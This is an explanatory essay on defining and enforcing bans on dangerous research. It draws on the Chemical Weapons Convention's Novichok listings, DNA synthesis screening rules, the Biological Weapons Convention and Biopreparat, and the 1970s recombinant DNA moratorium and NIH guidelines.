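The Soviet Union developed several families of nerve agents, known as Novichoks, during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the treaty's schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of poison. Any public list of dangerous things risks drawing attention to them in this way.

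The schedules therefore contained no entries for Novichok agents, but the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to produce or use them as weapons. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained Novichok and died just over a week later. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

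The poisonings led to the first change in the schedules since the treaty began. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two broad families of molecules. Each family had a common core with four parts that could vary, and Kelle reports an estimate of about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some further variations. Russia objected that the broad families might include substances of relatively low toxicity. It proposed a narrower version of the same two families that covered only seven molecules, along with some other chemicals.

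Member states adopted the broad families in November 2019, together with most of Russia's other additions. The changes were due to take effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019). Russia was probably right that the new entries cover too many chemicals. But this seems to have done little harm, because hardly anyone wants to make these molecules for anything but weapons. Costanzi and Koblentz note that the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents. A similarly broad definition in virology could stop research that many people want to do.

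Listing the agents gave inspectors specific sites to visit, because governments now had to declare the facilities that worked with those agents, describe planned activities every year and accept inspections. The general purpose criterion makes a hidden weapons programme illegal, but it doesn't identify which sites to inspect.

Listing could not reveal every facility, however, because governments did not have to declare those they had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet weapons scientists said the Novichok programme had begun. Costanzi and Koblentz observed that Russia would not have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before the new entries took effect.

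They also warned that the new entries still left out some known nerve agents. In August 2020, within three months of the change, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent that was not on the schedules. The OPCW found that it combined structural features from two of the new entries. The general purpose criterion covered the poisoning anyway. Kelle concludes that no list can be complete.

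Navalny survived, but he died in a Russian prison in February 2024. In the British foreign ministry's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. They held Russia responsible, but Russia denied it. Russia's representative to the OPCW also argued that toxins belong under the Biological Weapons Convention and that the OPCW should not discuss them, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*. But that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cover toxins, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Schedule 1 lists only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

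The case also shows that a judgement about purpose may come late. The Insider's *EU sanctions six Russians over their role in poisoning of Alexei Navalny* reports that the European Union sanctioned four employees of a Russian research centre who had published papers on making epibatidine, because it judged that they had helped develop it as a weapon. Epibatidine acts on receptors involved in pain, so a reviewer who saw the research before Navalny's death could have taken it for ordinary pharmacology.

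### Techniques and outcomes

The treaty deliberately defines toxic chemicals without regard to their origin or how they are made. Chemists can synthesise many toxins without the organisms that produce them in nature, so a ban on extracting poison from plants or animals would not stop people from synthesising it.

A ban on a technique is attractive because laboratory staff, funders and inspectors can apply it in advance by checking whether the planned procedure includes the forbidden step. But that step may have many harmless uses, and other steps may produce the same danger. For example, a ban on inserting genes into influenza viruses would stop useful vaccine research while still allowing somebody to make a virus more transmissible by passing it between animals.

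An outcome-based rule covers every method of reaching the forbidden result. The US rules on dangerous gain-of-function research are partly outcome-based, because they cover experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in listed ways. But somebody must predict the result before the experiment takes place. Specialists are best placed to do this, but they may have a stake in the answer, and even they can be wrong. For example, Australian scientists made a deadlier mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive.

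Legislators can forbid experiments that a competent researcher would reasonably expect to have the dangerous outcome. Such a rule doesn't cover experiments that have that outcome unexpectedly, and a cautious reviewer may block many experiments that would not have had it. Unexpected results are less of a problem with mirror-image bacteria, which nobody is likely to build by accident, but a ban on them would still need to specify which preparatory steps it covered.

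### Thresholds

Thresholds are the easiest kind of definition to check, if people can measure the quantity. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses several. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals is exempt from declarations and inspections. A factory that produces a weapons chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of its output and the factory is open to inspection. Officials can sometimes apply a threshold before work starts by calculating a factory's capacity from its design.

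Quantity is only an indirect measure of danger. The OPCW notes that a few milligrams of some nerve agents can kill a person, so a laboratory below the 100-gram limit could make thousands of lethal doses without its government having to declare it. Using the chemical as a weapon would still be illegal, but the exemption makes misuse harder to notice. A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it or to divide the work between several laboratories. Lowering the limit would catch more of them, but it would also create more paperwork for harmless research.

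### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Even a careful definition will mostly catch harmless projects if dangerous ones are rare enough. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 research projects are dangerous, and that reviewers use a definition that flags 95 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They catch 19 of the 20 dangerous projects, but they also flag 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only 19 of the 518 flagged projects are dangerous. The table shows what happens if they flag fewer harmless projects while still catching 95 per cent of the dangerous ones.

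| Share of harmless projects wrongly flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Dangerous projects flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499 | 19 | 518 | 3.7% |
| 1% | about 100 | 19 | about 119 | 16% |
| 0.2% | about 20 | 19 | about 39 | 49% |

The harmless projects outnumber the dangerous ones by 499 to 1. In the first row of the table, reviewers flag 95 per cent of dangerous projects and 5 per cent of harmless ones, which makes them 19 times as likely to flag a dangerous project. The flagged projects still include about 26 harmless ones for each dangerous one. For half of the flagged projects to be dangerous, reviewers would have to be 499 times as likely to flag a dangerous project as a harmless one.

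That would be difficult to achieve just by rewriting the definition. A narrower definition produces fewer false alarms but usually misses more dangerous work. If reviewers reduced their false alarms to 1 per cent but caught only 80 per cent of the dangerous projects, they would miss four instead of one. When a single accident could start a pandemic, those three extra misses might matter far more than the 400 or so harmless projects spared.

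Combining a list of agents with a review of likely outcomes can help. Suppose the list first narrows the 10,000 projects to 1,000 that include all 20 dangerous ones. If reviewers then judge likely outcomes with the same accuracy as before, they correctly flag 19 projects and wrongly flag 49, so 28 per cent of the flagged projects are dangerous. But reviewers will never see projects that use a dangerous agent missing from the list.

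### Ways to reduce the errors

A false alarm is a nuisance if it leads to a short conversation, but it could end a career if it leads to a prosecution. Rule-makers can therefore limit the outright ban to the clearest cases and create a grey zone where experts judge each project individually. American officials did something similar when they negotiated over the scope of the 2014 funding pause.

In the illustration, a second, equally accurate review of the 518 flagged projects would leave about 43, of which 18 would be dangerous, if the two reviews made independent mistakes. In practice, a harmless project that looks suspicious to one committee will probably look suspicious to the next, so the improvement would be smaller. On average, the second review would also miss about one of the 19 dangerous projects that the first one caught.

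Advance rulings would help researchers who are unsure whether a ban covers their work. A scientist would describe a planned experiment, and the regulator would give a binding answer before she spent money on it. This could reduce the chilling effect, especially if the regulator published its decisions with dangerous details removed. The ruling should cover only the experiment she described, so if the work took an unexpected turn, she would have to stop and ask again.

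Expiry dates deal with definitions that become too broad as knowledge improves. Regulators would have to justify each entry on a list again after a set number of years or let it lapse. However, political deadlock could end a rule that people still need. Letting a list expire is safer when a broader prohibition remains behind it, as the general purpose criterion does in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If an entry disappeared from the schedules, inspectors would no longer monitor the chemical, but poisoning people with it would still be illegal.

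Scheduled revision mainly fixes definitions that have become too narrow. The power to revise is not enough by itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could amend its schedules from the beginning, but they made no changes for 23 years. The first amendment came after the Salisbury attack, and it took effect more than 19 months after the first proposal. A fixed date for revision, with a scientific body responsible for proposing changes, would make it harder to delay changes until after someone has died.

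The treaty's members already hold periodic review conferences that could serve this purpose. Kelle wanted the 2023 conference to reaffirm that the general purpose criterion applies beyond wars between states, since the treaty's negotiators had been thinking mainly of use by armies rather than by assassins. The next conference is due in 2028, and Britain has called on members to use it to update the inspection system, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

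## Who can enforce a ban on research, and with what?

To enforce a ban, someone has to find out who is doing the forbidden research and make them stop. The table lists the available means, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Means | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Scientists who value their standing | Colleagues hear about the work | Outsiders and people working in secret |
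| Journals | Authors who want to publish there | Editors and referees read the manuscript | Anyone who publishes elsewhere or not at all |
| Funding conditions | Institutions that take the money | Applications, progress reports, complaints | Laboratories with private money |
| Institutional review | Researchers whose employer has a committee | The committee reads the plan | Researchers who misdescribe their plans |
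| Licensing | Everyone in the country who holds a listed agent | Inspections and stock records | Users of unlisted agents, and hidden laboratories |
| Control of supplies | Suppliers, and their customers indirectly | The supplier checks the order | Customers of careless suppliers, and people who make their own materials |
| Criminal law | Everyone within the country's jurisdiction | Police investigate, often after a tip or an attack | People abroad and people nobody suspects |
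| Treaties | Member governments | Inspections, if the treaty allows them; otherwise spies and defectors | Non-members and secret state programmes |

### Norms and journals

A professional norm costs almost nothing to maintain, and it can still apply to a scientist who moves abroad. It works best when scientists expect stricter restrictions if it fails. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at the NIH, told a US Senate committee that biologists were under heavy pressure to accept oversight or face prohibitions at the time of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA (Wolinetz, 2024, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*). Those guidelines are often cited as a case of scientists regulating themselves.

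Journals act after the experiment is over, so they can only limit how far the result spreads. Publishers of pathogen research now review manuscripts for details that could help someone cause harm, and they work with authors on how to present the findings. Withholding the method prevents other scientists from checking the work, and open-records laws may force the method's release anyway. The US government's biosecurity advisers once recommended against publishing two papers on avian influenza, then reversed their decision.

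### Funding conditions and committees

The NIH's guidelines have force because it writes them into the terms of its grants, though it is not a regulatory agency. The university receives the grant, not the individual scientist, so the whole institution can lose its funding or its eligibility for future awards if one laboratory breaches the terms. Wolinetz observes that institutions therefore often treat these terms as law. The July 2026 US policy on high-risk research also relies on accountability, which the NIH director said would apply to researchers, institutions and funders (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

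Funding conditions can apply to more than the funded project. If an institution receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, the NIH's guidelines cover all such research there, including work that a company pays for. Wolinetz thought it unclear how far the NIH could punish violations in work it had not funded. American funders have also required foreign laboratories to accept inspections by US officials, although US law doesn't apply to those laboratories.

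The NIH guidelines also created institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at each university or institute. Many of these committees now review other hazards too, but each institution decides whether they do, and the quality of the review depends on the institution's budget. The members know the laboratory and can ask for changes before work begins. However, they are often colleagues of the researchers they review, and they rely on those researchers to describe the experiment honestly.

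A rule that lists exactly what a committee must review can make the committee less likely to look for other risks. The US policy on dual-use research, developed in 2012 and 2014, required review only for seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents. Wolinetz warned of "checkbox compliance", since anyone who worked with a different agent could ignore the policy. But she also credited the policy with making researchers think about the dangers of their results as well as the danger of an agent escaping. By 2017 some institutions were voluntarily reviewing work outside the list.

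### Licensing laboratories and agents

Licensing binds private laboratories too. After somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress created a licensing system for "select agents", a list of nearly 70 pathogens and toxins. The system took effect in February 2003, and in 2024 Wolinetz described it as the only actual regulation in American biosecurity oversight. A scientist may work with a select agent only in a registered facility and only after the government has screened and approved her. Violators face fines and criminal penalties. These controls also burden legitimate research, which is one reason officials have hesitated to extend them to every worrying pathogen.

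The American licence mainly controls who may hold a pathogen, and the rules deal directly with only a few kinds of experiment. British law on genetically modified organisms comes closer to licensing the work itself. Whoever funds the work, a laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive before it starts certain projects with modified microbes, and it needs consent for projects in the two highest classes of risk.

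Inspectors visit only the laboratories they know about. Unlicensed ones have been discovered by accident, a problem that Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* criticizes. In Reedley, California, a city official found one in December 2022 because she noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Licensed institutions can also break the rules unknowingly. For years, the US Defense Department shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries because its staff believed they had killed the bacteria.

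### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Instead of watching every laboratory, a government can watch the companies that supply them. Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, and the company builds the molecule. A supplier can therefore look for signs of dangerous work before the customer has the material. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the procedure from the point of view of a company that sells DNA:

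1. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. If the comparison finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use.
3. The supplier decides whether to make the DNA or refuse the order.

Many suppliers follow a shared screening protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win customers from those that don't. For this reason, Jason Gammack wants the government to make screening compulsory.

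Screening misses some orders even when the supplier is conscientious, because a database is best at recognising things that resemble known threats. In October 2025 researchers found, in computer tests, that some proteins redesigned with AI could evade the screening software. They did not show that these proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

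Short pieces of DNA are also difficult to screen, because they carry less information about where they came from and each supplier normally sees only its own orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) says that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because there are new methods of joining short pieces. The three writers work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. One of its goals for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The three writers also want public information to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might miss a dangerous order, since a precise account would help anyone trying to place one.

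Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can modify existing DNA in many ways without ordering a new molecule (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Screening would do little to stop a virologist who started with a natural strain from a freezer and passed it between animals.

### The screening rules in late 2026

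The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening synthetic nucleic acid orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The government updated the baseline standards in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). In April 2024, the White House made federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework.

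The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, sets out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

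- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A new benchtop machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

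The policy formally binds only federally funded buyers, so privately funded laboratories and suppliers with no federally funded customers can ignore it. Older benchtop machines remain in use because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time.

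Only Congress can bind the whole American market. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI, along with some DNA suppliers, later urged Congress to require screening, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

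The European Union has proposed a binding screening rule but has not adopted one. The European Commission described national rules as "divergent or absent" in the text that the Council of the EU published. The proposed Biotech Act would make sellers, including online marketplaces, verify each customer's identity and legitimate need, refuse and report suspicious transactions, and keep records for three years, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Unlike the American policy, it would cover private buyers. A committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The British government issued screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.

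*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that, even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to American customers.

### Criminal law

A criminal ban applies even to people who need no grant, licence or supplier. Under American law, anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. It is also a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, even if prosecutors cannot prove a plan to use it as a weapon.

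The police usually become involved late. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the culprit had authorised access to anthrax, so a licensing requirement would not have stopped him.

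Severe penalties may discourage scientists from reporting mistakes. Wolinetz recommended a system for reporting laboratory accidents without punishment, like the one in aviation. A legislature can keep severe penalties and still encourage reporting by reserving prison for deliberate violations and protecting people who promptly report accidental ones.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Domestic law offers little protection against a government that runs the forbidden programme itself. The Biological Weapons Convention was meant to restrain governments. It opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in March 1975 and now has nearly 190 members.

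In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of thing. The first is any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity isn't justified by preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The second is any weapon, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in war. For example, a government may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but may not put it in a bomb. The article doesn't list pathogens or set numerical limits.

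The Biological Weapons Convention does not list research among the activities it forbids. A government can therefore study how a pathogen causes disease or survives in the air, provided it does not develop a weapon. The line between the two is hard to draw because defenders may want to know what an attacker could do. In September 2001, American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. US officials called the project defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the treaty because the clause on weapons contains no explicit exception for protective work.

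The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia took allegations about laboratories in Ukraine to the council in 2022, but only China voted with it for an investigation. Members have agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and defence programmes, but the agreement is not legally binding and many governments do not submit reports. A support unit of about four people in Geneva collects the reports.

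### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official custodians, along with Britain and the United States. Within about two years of signing, its leaders set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. It did make some, which gave it a plausible reason to recruit microbiologists, buy fermenters and keep dangerous bacteria, while many of its institutes developed weapons for the military.

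Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in his organisation. He also said a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if Moscow had ordered it to start. Historians treat some of Alibek's claims with caution, but other former insiders and later visits to the sites confirmed that the programme was very large.

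The first public evidence came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Years later, investigators mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant, according to the Hindustan Times.

Governments learned far more from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied any offensive work, but the equipment they saw, including a chamber for explosive tests, convinced the experts otherwise. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin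 acknowledged that the programme had continued after the treaty.

Russia then agreed to allow further British and American visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years. Outsiders have never inspected the main military laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### The failed attempt to add inspections

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to negotiate legally binding checks. By 2001 it had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and production plants, accept visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. A new international organisation would have run the system.

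The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a weapons laboratory could pass for a legitimate one, and that inspections would put the secrets of companies and defence programmes at risk. Supporters replied that inspections could be imperfect and still useful, because even occasional visits would force a government to spend more on hiding its programme and give insiders more chances to expose it.

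The history of Biopreparat gives both sides some support. Its civilian work was real, so a short visit to a randomly chosen site might have found nothing. But the 1991 visits produced useful evidence, after Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for. Inspectors with good intelligence could probably have detected a programme of that size, but they would have been much less likely to detect a dozen scientists working in one building.

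Talks about compliance and verification resumed after members created a new working group in December 2022, which aimed to finish its work by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. As of late 2026 the convention still had no inspectors and no binding verification system. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

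### Inspecting chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has inspectors. They work for the OPCW, which has about 500 staff. They check what governments declare, including any weapons and the factories that made them, and watch the weapons being destroyed. In a normal year they also visit around 240 industrial sites.

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these were gone, after the United States destroyed its remaining stock in Kentucky. No comparable figure exists for biological weapons, because members of the biological treaty never had to declare their stocks to an inspectorate.

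But the inspectors could only count the weapons they knew about. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, including a chlorine attack in Douma that killed 43 people. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected with his chemical weapons, far more than he had declared.

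Russia's case is similar. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile, almost 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok agent in Salisbury. Insiders were important here too. Vladimir Uglev, a lead developer of the Novichoks, later turned against the government, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

Under the treaty, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site that another government has not declared, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member requested one during the treaty's first 25 years. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

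### Why chemical stockpiles were easier to check

An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons to fight with them. The factories, storage bunkers and filled shells are difficult to hide, and destroying them safely takes years. Bacteria multiply, so a government that wants biological weapons can keep a small sample in a freezer and grow a large quantity when it wants one. It could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it afterwards.

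Nerve agents require some distinctive ingredients that have few civilian uses, and they can leave chemical traces that inspectors recognise. Anthrax in a laboratory is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme, because the bacterium occurs in nature and vaccine researchers need it. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Chemical factories can also have both civilian and military uses, but their products, equipment and consumption of raw materials give inspectors more to compare with their declared purpose.

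The contrast is weaker for small quantities. A few milligrams of Novichok for an assassination are about as hard to find as a vial of bacteria. A biological programme with tens of thousands of employees, however, has test sites and production halls that satellites can photograph. Treaty inspections are therefore much better at detecting preparations for war than at detecting single experiments. A team that wanted to make influenza more transmissible could work in one high-containment laboratory, with equipment that vaccine researchers also use. An inspector would have to read the team's notebooks and test its samples to discover what it had done.

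## What happened when biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments?

In a recombinant DNA experiment, a biologist cuts DNA from two sources, joins the pieces and puts the combined DNA into a host cell, usually a bacterium. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign genes along with its own. By 1974 researchers had put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

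The first objections concerned a plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put it into bacteria. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to warn him against putting such genes into a microbe that grows in people (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg dropped the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found an easy way to splice genes into plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Other scientists soon wrote to ask for plasmids, and Berg was shocked to learn that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

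### The Berg letter

On 26 July 1974 the journal *Science* published a letter from Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that the strain did not already have. This included combining resistances to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
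2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The biologists wanted scientists to think carefully before putting animal genes into bacteria, because animal DNA might contain sequences related to tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Most other gene splicing could continue without restriction.

The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile research. To prepare for ending the halt, they asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

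### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976).

The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards, strictest at the start. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Besides the usual cabinets and filters, they recommended *biological containment*, which means using bacteria and plasmids that are unlikely to survive and spread outside the laboratory.

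Biological containment allowed the participants to change which experiments were halted. In the Berg letter, scientists had asked researchers to defer splicing DNA from animal viruses, but researchers could now do this if they used weakened hosts in a moderately secure laboratory. The participants still wanted to defer work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

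The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's draft as interim rules as soon as the meeting ended, so the original halt lasted seven months. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) describes a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the two years include the wait for the NIH's own guidelines, and the halt never covered the whole field.

### The 1976 guidelines

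The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six things that they prohibited:

1. using DNA from listed dangerous pathogens, such as Lassa virus, or from cancer-causing viruses of moderate risk;
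2. deliberately splicing genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
3. making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species;
4. releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA into the environment;
5. giving a microbe a drug resistance that it was not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a useful drug less effective;
6. growing more than ten litres of a culture known to make harmful products, unless the advisory committee granted an exception.

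All other experiments needed a combination of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment ranged from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, a weakened strain that had passed tests in animals. The table shows the requirements for putting unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*.

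| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4, or P3 with a weaker host | EK2 with P4, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Experiments with primate DNA required the strictest precautions because the genes might function in people and the tissue might contain viruses that infect people. No EK3 strain existed yet, so anyone who wanted to clone unsorted human DNA needed one of the few P4 laboratories. A researcher who first purified a harmless gene to 99 per cent could lower either the P or the EK level by one.

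At first the guidelines bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Several other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants. In 1976 Britain issued separate guidelines, which were similar in many ways but banned no experiment outright.

Some local politicians thought the NIH had not gone far enough. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, halted work that needed P3 or P4 containment while a panel of residents studied the risks. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the council lifted the halt in early 1977 after a rancorous debate. Several other local governments imposed halts.

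The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. A revision that December lowered many containment levels and exempted some experiments. By the early 1980s, most routine work with the standard strain of *E. coli* required only ordinary good practice. In 1982, the NIH replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case approval.

### How well did scientists keep to the rules?

Nobody is known to have broken the voluntary halt. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", although many scientists had protested. There were no inspectors, so a secret breach could have gone unnoticed. But few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it.

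Cook-Deegan counts two violations of the later guidelines. The first was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), early in 1977. Axel Ullrich used the plasmid pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene, and Peter Seeburg used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone. The NIH's committee had provisionally approved pBR322, but the agency's director had not yet given the certification that the rules required. The mistake seems to have been innocent at first, because Ullrich had heard about the approval by telephone. It is less clear when the team learned that the plasmid had not been certified. Cook-Deegan gives the date as 1 March in one passage and 4 February in another, and Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the gene on 2 March.

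Ullrich destroyed the bacteria later that month and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. The heads of his laboratory announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt, which *Science* revealed in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly. The NIH took no further action. The breach created no extra danger, since pBR322 turned out to be safer than its certified replacement.

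Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, committed the other violation deliberately. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The American rules still applied to him, and he lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

At Harvard, Charles Thomas called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary" but followed the guidelines. The NIH suspended his grants for recombinant DNA work for five months over missing paperwork before investigators cleared him.

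### The race to clone human insulin

People with diabetes then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Three groups hoped to make bacteria produce human insulin: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, the UCSF laboratories where Ullrich worked, and Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976. Their race is a good test of displacement because the NIH rules made one route to the gene much harder than another.

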